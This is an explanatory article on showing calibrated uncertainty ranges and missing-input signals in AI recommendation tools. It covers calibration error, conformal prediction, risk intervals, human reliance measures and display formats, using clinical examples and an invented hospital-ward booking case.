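# Calibrated uncertainty ranges and missing-input signals in AI recommendation interfaces

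## Why a recommendation needs more than a single number

An AI recommendation interface is the screen or text through which an AI system gives a person a prediction or advice. For example, UK doctors enter a patient's details into QRISK3 to estimate the patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years and to help decide whether the patient should take statins. Other examples are a sales forecast on a planner's screen and a language model's answer to a question about a drug. The person can follow or reject the output, so they have to judge how far to trust it in the case at hand.

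Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that most clinical prediction models provide only a point prediction, a single value without a range. They compare two calculators for patients with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, the CRASH tool estimates the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 0.59 and shows a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. The IMPACT tool shows no interval, so a doctor who uses it cannot tell whether the estimate is precise or could almost as easily have been very different.

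### Where the uncertainty comes in

The inputs to a recommendation already contain error. Hospitals define and measure the same quantity in different ways, and some values are absent. A missing input is information that the model needs but does not have for the case at hand, and a case's missingness pattern is the record of which inputs are present and which are absent. Developers often fill the gap by imputation, which means entering an estimate so that the model can run. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) used data on ovarian tumours in which 31% of patients had no value for the blood marker CA125. They estimated the missing values from the other five inputs. A model that receives only the filled-in value cannot distinguish it from a laboratory result.

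A patient's risk estimate also depends on how the model was built and which sample it was trained on. Barreñada and colleagues measured how much. They combined 33 modelling approaches, 6 ways of defining and handling the data and 3 hospitals as the source of patients, and trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples. They then ran all 59,400 models on the same 100 patients. When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of the risk estimates for a patient spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. When the combination varied too, the span was still 0.39 with 10,000 training patients. At that size, an average of 11% of the models put a patient on the opposite side of the surgery threshold (a risk of 0.1) from the majority. Yet the models were good by the usual standard, giving a patient with cancer a higher risk than one without about 92% of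 the time.

The large training sets in that study were synthetic, and the spread depends on which recipes the researchers chose to include. Still, the result matters for anyone reading a printed interval, because the usual interval for a single finished model reflects chance variation in the training sample and leaves out other sources of uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more or better training data could reduce. It is greatest for out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike those the developers used to train and test the model. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in outcomes that the available inputs cannot explain, however much training data there is. Even the best possible model would make the same prediction for two patients with identical inputs, though their outcomes may differ.

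Many systems attach a confidence score, the stated chance that their answer is right, but a number between 0 and 1 need not behave like a probability. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give the example of softmax values, which a neural network gets by rescaling its last layer of outputs so that they add up to 1. The rescaling doesn't tie these values to real frequencies, so they may lack calibration, the agreement between stated uncertainty and observed frequency. If scores are calibrated, about 80% of the cases given 80% turn out as predicted.

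The interface can also discard information. If it shows only "refer" or "do not refer", with a threshold of 0.1, a patient with a risk of 0.11 and a patient with a risk of 0.95 get the same message. The person making the decision may also know something the model does not, such as a clue that a doctor noticed while examining the patient but that appears in no record. Hullman and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated probability is right only relative to the model's inputs, so someone who follows it over better private information can make a worse decision.

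### A range for the outcome and a range for the risk

A prediction interval, such as "between 6 and 10 days in hospital," is a range meant to contain the actual outcome with a stated frequency, for example 90% of the time. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the actual outcome falls inside the range shown. A useful interval also has to be narrow, since a range of 0 to 1,000 days would almost always contain the outcome. When the outcome is a category, such as a diagnosis, the equivalent is a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the right one with a stated frequency. Conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors on held-out cases, can build both intervals and sets with guaranteed average coverage.

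The CRASH interval of 0.477 to 0.693 describes uncertainty about a patient's risk of a bad outcome, not about whether that patient will have one. Riley and colleagues give the example of a five-year risk of death of 0.3. The doctor can tell the patient that, of 100 people with the same characteristics, the model predicts 30 will die within five years. Nobody knows whether this patient will be among the 30, and even an extremely narrow interval around the 0.3 would not change that.

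### An invented example: booking a rehabilitation place

Suppose a tool predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital from a frailty score and a blood marker. The ward must decide today whether to book a rehabilitation place, which the patient will need if the stay exceeds 10 days. A needless booking costs 1 unit and a missed one costs 4. (The tool, the ward and the costs are all invented.)

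If *p* is the chance of a stay over 10 days, booking wastes 1 unit with probability 1 − *p*, for an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Not booking loses 4 units with probability *p*, for an expected loss of 4*p*. Booking has the lower expected loss when 1 − *p* is less than 4*p*, which means *p* exceeds 1/(1+4), or 20%. If the two mistakes had equal losses, the threshold would be 50%.

Now the tool predicts 8 days. That is less than 10, so the ward would not book based on the prediction alone, but the right decision also depends on how far off the tool tends to be. The table assumes normally distributed errors around the prediction, with a standard deviation of either 1 day or 3.16 days. The larger value might occur when the blood marker is missing.

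| Standard deviation of the error | 90% prediction interval | Chance of a stay over 10 days | Expected cost of booking | Expected cost of not booking | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.4 to 9.6 days | about 2% | 0.98 | 0.09 | Do not book |
| 3.16 days | 2.8 to 13.2 days | about 26% | 0.74 | 1.05 | Book |

A range helps when it can change the action. A prediction of 8 days can call for opposite actions depending on the error, and a screen that shows only "8 days" hides the difference. With a prediction of 16 days, the chance of a stay over 10 days is at least 97% with either error, so the ward books regardless.

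The range can include 10 days even when the ward should not book. With a standard deviation of 2 days, the 90% interval runs from 4.7 to 11.3 days, but the chance of a stay over 10 days is only about 16%, below the threshold. Booking becomes the better choice at a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 days. For a ward that faces only this one decision, the chance itself ("26% chance of a stay over 10 days") would be more useful than an interval from which the ward has to guess that chance.

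An interval around a risk can be wide and still settle a decision if it lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a paper on how much data clinical models need, gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider when the ten-year cardiovascular risk reaches 0.1. Every value in the very wide interval from 0.3 to 0.95 supports treatment. The much narrower interval from 0.05 to 0.3 leaves the decision open because it includes values on both sides of 0.1.

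When a risk interval leaves a decision open and the choice has to be made now, a doctor should use the average of the plausible risks, which can lead to a different decision than the model's single estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy at a risk of 0.05 or more. He would have the biopsy based on the 0.051 given by the model's equation, but not based on the mean of all the plausible risks, which is 0.047. If the choice can wait, a wide interval is a reason to look for more information first.

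There are serious objections to showing uncertainty to patients. A single risk is already hard to explain, an interval makes it harder, and some people find the added uncertainty distressing. Riley and colleagues want models to report uncertainty but do not want doctors to present it to every patient by default. The same interval can also matter to one person and not to another. If a model estimates the risk of prostate cancer at 0.005, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.10, a man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably decline further tests, while a healthy man of 40 might want them.

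### How to tell whether people rely on advice appropriately

A range can be statistically sound without helping the person who reads it, so researchers also need to measure what people do with the advice. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, underreliance means rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

Many studies count these errors from the advice, the final decision and the truth. That leaves a gap. If a nurse had already decided to book the place and the tool then recommends booking, her decision shows nothing about whether she relied on the tool. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the point in general form: nobody can infer reliance when the first judgment and the advice agree. Researchers therefore usually ask for a judgment first, then show the advice, then ask for a final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From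 Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this sequence. (Twenty also used novices, which is a reason for caution about how far the results carry over to doctors or forecasters.)

For a yes-or-no decision, four outcomes are possible when the person and the tool disagree:

| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
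| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Overreliance |

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer et al., 2023) measures reliance with two proportions. When a person's first judgment is wrong and the AI's advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice. When the first judgment is right and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps that judgment. Suppose ward staff initially disagree with the tool about 50 patients. The tool is right about 30 of them and the staff switch for 24, so their relative AI reliance is 80%. The staff are right about the other 20 and keep their judgment for 8, so their relative self-reliance is 40%. A single combined score would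 hide the fact that the staff follow most of the bad advice as well as most of the good.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether people follow the AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with three yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in two of them, and the person follows it in two, so the agreement rate is 67%. If the person overrides the one wrong answer, accuracy is 100%. If the person follows the wrong answer and overrides a right one, accuracy is 33%.

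Trust ratings also track behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far they agreed with the AI's advice (a correlation of 0.425). Designers also can't tell from a high rating whether the reliance was deserved. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), a rating of closeness to the AI, which included questions about trust, correlated almost as strongly with overreliance (0.22) as with accuracy (0.26).

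Even a score for appropriate reliance can improve without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no evidence that people had become better at telling the two apart. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Any display that makes people follow more advice, right and wrong alike, will raise such a score as long as most of the advice is right.

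Hullman and colleagues describe another problem with scoring decisions by how things turned out. In the ward example, suppose 100 patients each have a 26% chance of a long stay. Booking for all of them looks wrong in 74 cases, while booking for none looks wrong in 26. Simple accuracy therefore favors never booking, even though booking for everyone has the lower cost, at about 74 units against 105.

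Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, deal with this by measuring everything in payoffs. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows, for each case, whether the AI or the person is the better bet. Let *R* be the ideal decision-maker's expected payoff and *R*₀ the payoff from always following whichever of the two is better on average. Let *B* be the payoff that people actually achieve, and *R*ₘ what the ideal decision-maker would achieve if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as people do. The total shortfall, *R* − *B*, then splits into two parts, each expressed as a share of the possible gain *R* − *R*₀:

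- Reliance loss, (*R* − *R*ₘ)/(*R* − *R*₀), comes from following the AI too often or too seldom.
- Discrimination loss, (*R*ₘ − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀), comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations brought no improvement because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues also found that people followed the AI too often, but nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The ideal payoff is hard to estimate when every question is different, so the main analysis uses an upper bound, though a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. For that task, a message that raised or lowered trust in the AI equally on every question would have recovered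 almost none of the loss. People needed a signal that varied by question and was less favorable where the AI was more likely to be wrong.

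## How a calibrated range is computed

A developer checks a tool's probabilities by comparing them with what happened to past patients. Suppose the ward's tool now gives each patient a 10%, 30%, 70% or 90% chance of staying more than 10 days, and the developer looks up 1,000 patients who have since gone home. (These numbers are invented.)

| Stated chance | Patients | Long stays | Observed frequency | Gap (points) | Gap × share of patients |
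|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 60 | 12% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 300 | 120 | 40% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 150 | 90 | 60% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 | 0.5 |

A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot, graphs this table with the stated chance on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The points of a perfectly calibrated tool lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 10% and 30% lie above it and those for 70% and 90% lie below it, so the tool's stated chances are too extreme.

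Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap across patients:

ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |*o*ₖ − *p*ₖ|

*n* is the total number of patients, *n*ₖ is the number in group *k*, *o*ₖ is the observed frequency in that group, and *p*ₖ is the average chance the tool gave patients in that group. For the ward's tool, the last column adds up to 6 percentage points, which is an ECE of 0.06.

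Observed frequencies are noisy in small groups, so a good diagram also shows their margin of error. Riley and colleagues include one for a model that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning within five years. For patients with an estimated risk of 0.8, the 95% interval for the actual risk ran from 0.78 to 1.00, which is consistent with the estimate. For patients with an estimated risk of 0.2, it ran from about 0.25 to 0.45. This could be due to chance, or the model may underestimate these patients' risk.

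Most tools give many different chances, so the developer has to sort them into groups before measuring calibration, and errors within a group can cancel. Suppose a tool gives half the patients in a group a 25% chance and the other half 35%, but the true frequencies are 35% and 25%. The average stated chance and the average true frequency are both 30%, so the measured gap is zero, although every stated chance is off by 10 points. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that grouping can lower the measured calibration error, sometimes by a very large amount, but never raise it.

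Without grouping similar predictions, tiny changes in them can greatly change the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose half of all patients are certain to have a long stay and half are certain not to. A tool that gives everyone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated. If the tool adds a tiny, different amount to each patient's 50%, no two patients have the same stated chance, so the observed frequency at each chance is either 0 or 1 and the ECE jumps from 0 to about 0.5. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the groups used to calculate it.

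A developer can often correct a miscalibrated tool without retraining the model. The simplest way is to replace each stated chance with the frequency observed in its group, so that 30% on the ward's screen becomes 40%. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as the stated chance rises. Temperature scaling, in the version Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, fits a logistic curve with only two adjustable numbers, so it needs less data than the other methods but can correct only simple distortions. All three methods need cases the model did not train on.

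### Why calibration is not enough

In the table, 310 of the 1,000 patients stayed more than 10 days. A tool that gave every patient a 31% chance of staying that long would have a calibration error of zero, but it couldn't help the ward decide whom to book for. The ward books a rehabilitation place for any patient whose chance exceeds 20%, so it would book for everyone and waste 690 bookings, at a cost of 690 units.

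The miscalibrated tool does better because its stated chances, though wrong, separate patients who need different decisions. The ward would book for the 500 patients with a stated chance of 30% or more and waste 250 of those bookings, at 1 unit each. It would also miss 60 long stays, at 4 units each, for a total of 490 units.

Ranges can have the right coverage without distinguishing between patients. If 90% of past stays lasted between 2 and 30 days, a tool could show "2 to 30 days" for every patient and have 90% coverage. Useful ranges have to be narrow overall but wider for patients whose stays are harder to predict. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call this adaptivity. They warn that the method with the smallest average range is not necessarily the best, because it may achieve that average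 by making ranges too narrow for hard cases.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction works with any finished model. For a target coverage of 1 − α (so α is 0.1 for a 90% range), the developer does the following:

1. Split the past cases in two. Train the model on one part and hold out the other, which contains *n* cases.
2. Run the finished model on each held-out case and record the absolute error, the distance between the prediction and the actual outcome.
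3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
4. For a new case, add that error to the prediction and subtract it from the prediction. The two results are the ends of the range.

Suppose the ward has 19 held-out patients, and the tool's errors, in days, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 3.1 and 4.7. The position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 3.1 days. If the tool predicts 8 days for a new patient, the range is 4.9 to 11.1 days.

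The calculation uses 20 instead of 19 because it includes the new patient's error, which is still unknown. If the new patient is no different in kind from the other 19, that error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. The range contains the actual stay whenever the error takes one of the first 18 places, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%.

The correction matters a lot when there are few held-out cases. If the ward had 10 held-out patients and took the 9th smallest error, a new patient's error would fall within it only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time. The corrected position is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the ward would use the largest error instead, giving a coverage of 10/11, or 91%. With fewer than nine held-out cases, the corrected position is higher than the number of cases, and only an infinitely wide range would meet the 90% target.

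The argument does not depend on how the model works or how accurate it is. A poor model makes large errors, so it gets a wide range. But the held-out cases must not be used to build or choose the model. If a developer tries two models and keeps the one with smaller errors on those cases, those errors may be smaller than the model's errors on new patients, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The 90% is also an average over the many sets of held-out patients that the ward might have drawn. The ward has only one set, and an unlucky set can contain mostly patients whose stays are easy to predict. With 19 held-out patients, the ranges have about an 8% chance of containing the actual stay for fewer than 80% of future patients. With 1,000 held-out patients, that share typically falls between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 enough for most purposes.

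For categories such as diagnoses, error can't be measured as a distance, so the developer needs another score, or measure of how poorly the model's prediction fits the truth. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The developer sorts the scores of the held-out cases and takes the one at the same corrected position. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For a patient whose four possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

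This rule produces the smallest sets on average, but its coverage tends to be too low for hard cases and too high for easy ones. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore describe an alternative, adaptive prediction sets, which uses a running total as the score. The developer lists the diagnoses from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities, stopping after the correct diagnosis. If the total at the corrected position is 0.90, a new patient's set includes diagnoses in the same order until their probabilities add up to at least 0.90. The patient above gets three diagnoses (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.95), while a patient with one diagnosis at 0.97 gets only that one.

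### Ranges that vary in width

The ward's range is always the prediction plus or minus 3.1 days. That is too wide for patients with predictable recoveries and too narrow for patients whose stays depend on complications. One remedy is to train another model to estimate the size of each patient's error, then divide each held-out error by its estimate and sort the resulting ratios. The range for a new patient is then the prediction plus or minus the chosen ratio times that patient's estimated error.

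Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from two estimated quantiles rather than a single prediction. A quantile is a value below which a given share of outcomes falls. For a 90% range, the developer trains a model to estimate, from the patient's inputs, the lengths of stay below which 5% and 95% of similar patients would fall.

The training rule for these estimates penalises underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for each day the actual stay exceeds the estimate and 0.05 for each day it falls short. The total penalty is lowest when about 95% of stays are below the estimate. For the 5% quantile, the rule swaps the two penalties.

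The estimated quantiles may be wrong, so the developer checks them on held-out cases. If *L*(*x*) and *U*(*x*) are the lower and upper estimates for a patient with inputs *x*, and *y* is the actual stay, the score is

*s*(*x*, *y*) = max{*L*(*x*) − *y*, *y* − *U*(*x*)}

The score is the distance from the stay to the nearer end of the estimated range, positive when the stay falls outside the range and negative when it falls inside. If the estimated range is 5 to 9 days, a stay of 11 days scores 2 and a stay of 7 days scores −2. The developer sorts the scores and, as before, takes the one at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), called *q*. The final range runs from *L*(*x*) − *q* to *U*(*x*) + *q*, so *q* widens the original ranges if they were too narrow, when it is positive, and shrinks them if they were too wide, when it is negative.

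Suppose the correction *q*, which is the same for every patient, is 0.8 days. A patient with a low frailty score and estimated quantiles of 5 and 9 days gets a range of 4.2 to 9.8 days. A frail patient with quantiles of 6 and 19 days gets 5.2 to 19.8 days. The frail patient's range is wider because lengths of stay varied more among frail patients in the training data, which pushed their two quantiles further apart.

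The conformal step therefore corrects the average coverage, but not errors in how the widths vary between patients. If the quantile model wrongly treats frail patients as easy to predict, their ranges will still be too narrow compared with everyone else's. Angelopoulos and Bates nonetheless prefer quantile regression to an estimated standard deviation when both are possible. Quantile regression estimates the 5% and 95% points directly, whereas a standard deviation has no fixed relation to those points unless the errors follow a known distribution.

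### What the 90% covers

The formal guarantee is P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α, where *Y* is the new case's actual outcome and *C*(*X*) is the range computed from its inputs *X*. The probability is over the random choice of both the held-out cases and the new case. The guarantee requires these cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging population meet this condition. Patients from a different hospital, or from the same hospital after it changes its discharge rules, may not meet it, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

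Even when the condition holds, 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose the ward checks its ranges on another 1,000 patients:

| Group | Patients | Ranges that contained the actual stay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less frail | 740 | 718 | 97% |
| Frail | 260 | 182 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The tool meets its target exactly, yet its ranges miss the actual stay for 3 in 10 frail patients. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) makes the general point that coverage can exceed the target for easy cases and fall far below it for hard ones. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the ranges always contain the outcome in the large group and never in the small one, overall coverage is still 90%.

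The way staff use the screen can also create such a group. If they look at the range only when the prediction is close to the 10-day limit, coverage among those patients is what matters to them, and the overall average doesn't guarantee it.

To fix coverage for each group, the developer keeps a separate list of held-out errors for that group and takes the corrected position within the list. In the ward, this would widen the ranges for frail patients and narrow them for the others, and both groups would have at least 90% coverage on average. The same method works for groups of patients who have the same inputs missing. But the developer has to choose the groups in advance, and each group needs enough held-out cases. Dividing patients by frailty, age, sex and hospital together soon leaves some groups with fewer than the nine cases that a finite 90% range requires.

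A guarantee for each patient would require treating every patient as a separate group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the data. The result applies to inputs such as an exact blood measurement, where no two patients share a value. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that any method with guaranteed 90% coverage at every such value, whatever the data look like, must return an infinitely wide range at least 90% of the time. This is because patients with a value absent from the records could have completely different stays, and no finite set of records can rule this out. A tool could do equally well without any data by showing "any length of stay" to a random 90% of patients and an empty range to the rest.

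If the model can learn how outcomes vary for each kind of patient, coverage for individual values approaches the target as the data grow. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses that the developer still needs to test how close a particular tool comes. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest reporting the lowest coverage found in any group, and also grouping cases by the width of the range to check coverage in each group. The check by width is especially relevant for an interface because, if the narrowest ranges contain the outcome only 80% of the time, the ranges that look most precise will mislead users the most.

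A split conformal range depends on the patient's inputs, but the 90% describes how often the procedure's ranges contain the actual stay across patients. "For about 90% of our patients, ranges computed this way contain the actual stay" is therefore accurate, provided that the patients still resemble the held-out cases. "There is a 90% chance that this patient will stay between 4.9 and 11.1 days" claims too much. Hullman and colleagues found that applied papers occasionally describe split conformal ranges as "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty, which can suggest this stronger claim.

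### Where an interval around a risk comes from

The CRASH calculator's risk interval, 0.477 to 0.693, is calculated differently. It describes how much the estimate might have changed if the developers had built the model on another sample of the same size from the same population.

For a standard regression model such as CRASH, developers can calculate the interval from the statistical uncertainty in the model's fitted coefficients. Bootstrapping works for almost any model. The developer draws patients at random from the training data, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original. The developer then rebuilds the model from that sample and estimates the risk for the patient being assessed. After 1,000 or more rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates forms the interval. A fitted Bayesian model already gives a probability distribution for each patient's risk, so developers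 can take the interval directly from that distribution.

Riley and colleagues used bootstrapping to compare two models of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one built from 40,830 patients and the other from 500 of them. The smaller model estimated one patient's risk at 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. A doctor could not tell from that interval whether the patient's risk was fairly low or very high.

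Intervals are also wider for people with unusual combinations of characteristics, because the training data contain few similar patients. Riley and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer patients starting chemotherapy, in which estimates of the risk of needing acute care were more uncertain for Black patients than for those of other ethnic groups.

Most existing calculators can't produce such intervals because their developers released only the equation for the point prediction. Researchers who test the model on new patients can instead use the margin around the calibration curve, as in the breast cancer example. That margin is less specific to each patient, since everyone with an estimated risk of 0.8 gets the same interval of 0.78 to 1.00, including a patient whose characteristics were rare in the data.

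A narrow risk interval depends on assumptions that a conformal range does not need. Suppose every patient's true risk lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the inputs include an exact measurement that is different for every patient. A theorem by Angelopoulos and colleagues then implies that any method guaranteed to produce valid 95% risk intervals for every possible pattern of data must give intervals at least 0.40 wide on average, however many patients the developer has. The CRASH interval is only 0.216 wide. Logistic regression can give narrower intervals because it assumes that risk follows a smooth curve of a particular shape as the inputs change. If that assumption is wrong, the interval can be narrow and miss the true risk. An interval from a poorly calibrated model can fail in the same way, so Riley and colleagues insist that developers aim for good calibration first.

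### Why people may mistake it for a range of outcomes

A risk interval and a prediction interval look alike on a screen because both are two numbers with a percentage attached, and both seem to describe what could happen to the patient. They differ clearly when the outcome is yes or no. The CRASH patient's outcome will be either bad (1) or not (0), and the risk interval contains neither value. A 95% prediction set for this patient would have to include both outcomes, since neither is close to 95% likely.

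A confidence interval around a predicted risk does not include the chance variation in how many cases occur among people with that risk. If the risk were exactly 11%, groups of 100 people would still usually contain anywhere from about 5 to 17 cases. With enough training data, the interval shrinks to almost nothing, but the variation between groups stays the same. The usual explanation in terms of 100 similar people can add to the confusion between the two. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* explains a ten-year risk of 11% as 11 out of 100 people with the same risk factors, then says that another 100 such people might include 10 or 12 cases and that confidence intervals reflect this variation.

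Riley and colleagues also do not separate uncertainty about the risk from variation in outcomes between groups when they suggest telling a patient with an estimated risk of 0.8 that between about 78 and 100 of 100 similar people will have a recurrence. That statement is accurate for the average of many groups of 100, but if the true risk were 0.78, a particular group could easily have only 72 recurrences.

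The mistake is harder to notice with lengths of stay, because an interval for the average and a range for one patient are both in days. Suppose 100 past patients match a new patient exactly, and their stays average 8 days with a standard deviation of 3.16 days. The 90% interval for the average runs from about 7.5 to 8.5 days, and the 90% range for the new patient's stay from about 2.8 to 13.2 days. Staff who read "7.5 to 8.5 days" as this patient's range would see no reason to book a rehabilitation place, even though booking is the cheaper choice, as in the first ward example.

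One way to avoid a second range is to express the precision of a risk estimate as a number of patients. *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk*, a trade-press summary of a 2025 paper by Thomassen and colleagues, describes this approach. The number is roughly how many patients just like this one would give an equally precise estimate if a doctor counted their outcomes. For the CRASH patient, a rough calculation from the width of the interval gives about 80. "As precise as a count of 80 similar patients" is hard to misread as a forecast of the patient's outcome. However, the figure depends on an accurate estimate of the model's variance, and for many machine-learning models bootstrapping has no formal guarantee of providing one.

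## What people do with ranges and prediction sets

Two screens can show the same calibrated uncertainty but leave the reader with very different amounts of work. In the earlier ward example, the tool predicts a stay of 8 days, with a standard deviation of 3.16 days and a 26% chance of a stay over 10 days. The ward should book a rehabilitation place whenever that chance is above 20%.

| Format | What the screen shows | What the reader must do |
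|---|---|---|
| Error bar | A line from 2.8 to 13.2 days, with a mark at 8 | Guess how much of the chance lies beyond 10 days |
| Density curve | A hump that peaks at 8 days | Judge the area beyond 10 days as a share of the whole |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots along a scale of days, 5 of them beyond 10 | Count the dots and book if there are more than 4 |
| Needle | A pointer at 26% on a scale from 0 to 100% | Compare the pointer with 20% |
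| Traffic light | An amber light | Know which chances the designer made amber |
| List of possible answers | "Short stay or long stay" | Choose between them without probabilities |

The error bar is compact, but the reader has to guess how the chance is spread along it. With a standard deviation of 2 days, the bar runs from 4.7 to 11.3 days. A reader who treats every length of stay inside it as equally likely would put the chance of a long stay at about 23% and book, although the actual chance is 16%. A density curve corrects this mistake by showing that stays near 8 days are the most likely, but the reader still has to compare areas by eye.

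A quantile dotplot lets readers count dots instead of judging an area. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. Three dots lie beyond 10 days when the standard deviation is 2 days and five when it is 3.16, so the four-dot rule gives the right answer in both cases. The needle is even quicker to read for this one decision, but it doesn't show the length of stay, so a colleague who needs to know about stays over 14 days would require another needle.

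With a traffic light, the designer sets the threshold instead of the reader. If amber covers chances from 10% to 40%, then 16% and 26% look the same, although the ward should book only at 26%. A light that changes colour at 20% would give this ward the answer, but it would mislead a ward where a missed booking is nine times as bad as a needless one, because the threshold there is 10%. The list also looks the same at a 16% and a 26% chance of a long stay. Neither answer reaches 90% on its own at either chance, so a 90% prediction set contains both.

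### Adding uncertainty to a prediction

By this arithmetic, a dotplot or a needle should work better than an error bar. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) recruited people online to test whether they do the arithmetic and whether seeing the uncertainty helps them at all. In the first experiment, 445 people each read 40 short descriptions of individuals from census, credit or student records and chose between two answers, such as whether a student would pass or fail a class. One group had no help, one saw the AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a display of its probability. After each choice, participants rated their confidence and then learned whether they had been right.

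Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The published test statistics imply a *d* of about 1.15 for the prediction alone compared with no help, and about 0.27 for the uncertainty display compared with the prediction alone. The second gain was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049), though the researchers had registered the hypothesis in advance. People who saw the uncertainty did not take noticeably longer, and they were more often sure when they were right and unsure when they were wrong.

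In the second experiment, all 600 participants saw uncertainty information, as either a single probability or a range of probabilities, on either a needle or a dotplot. Marusich and colleagues had expected the dotplot to work better for ranges, because it showed which values were more likely while the needle showed only the span. Neither format difference had a detectable effect on accuracy (*p* = 0.60 for single probability against range, 0.69 for needle against dotplot). Each comparison had 300 people per group, so a true difference of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation is unlikely.

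The benefit in the first experiment therefore came from a single probability, and nothing in the second suggests that adding a range helps further. These ranges also differed from the ones in the ward example. Marusich and colleagues created 100 slightly altered copies of each case, ran the model on all of them and took a 95% interval of the resulting probabilities. The ranges show how much the probability changes when the inputs change slightly, but not how much outcomes vary or how the model would have differed with another training sample.

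The researchers checked the quality of these estimates before showing them, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Scores were low for cases the model got right and high for cases it got wrong, but this is almost guaranteed in a two-way choice. The model gives the answer it picks a probability above 50%, so the squared gap is below 0.25 when that answer is right and above 0.25 when it is wrong. The check therefore doesn't show that predictions given 80% came true 80% of the time.

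The task also gave participants little reason to use uncertainty information. They had the same information as the AI, and both kinds of mistake counted equally. Someone with nothing to add would do best by accepting every prediction, whether the model's confidence was 55% or 95%. Of the 298 people in the first experiment who saw the AI's predictions, 289 did no better than they would have by always accepting them. Seven of the nine exceptions had seen the uncertainty display. In the ward, by contrast, a missed booking is four times as bad as a needless one, so the probability can change the right action. An experiment in which one mistake is worse than the other would better test whether ranges help people decide what to do.

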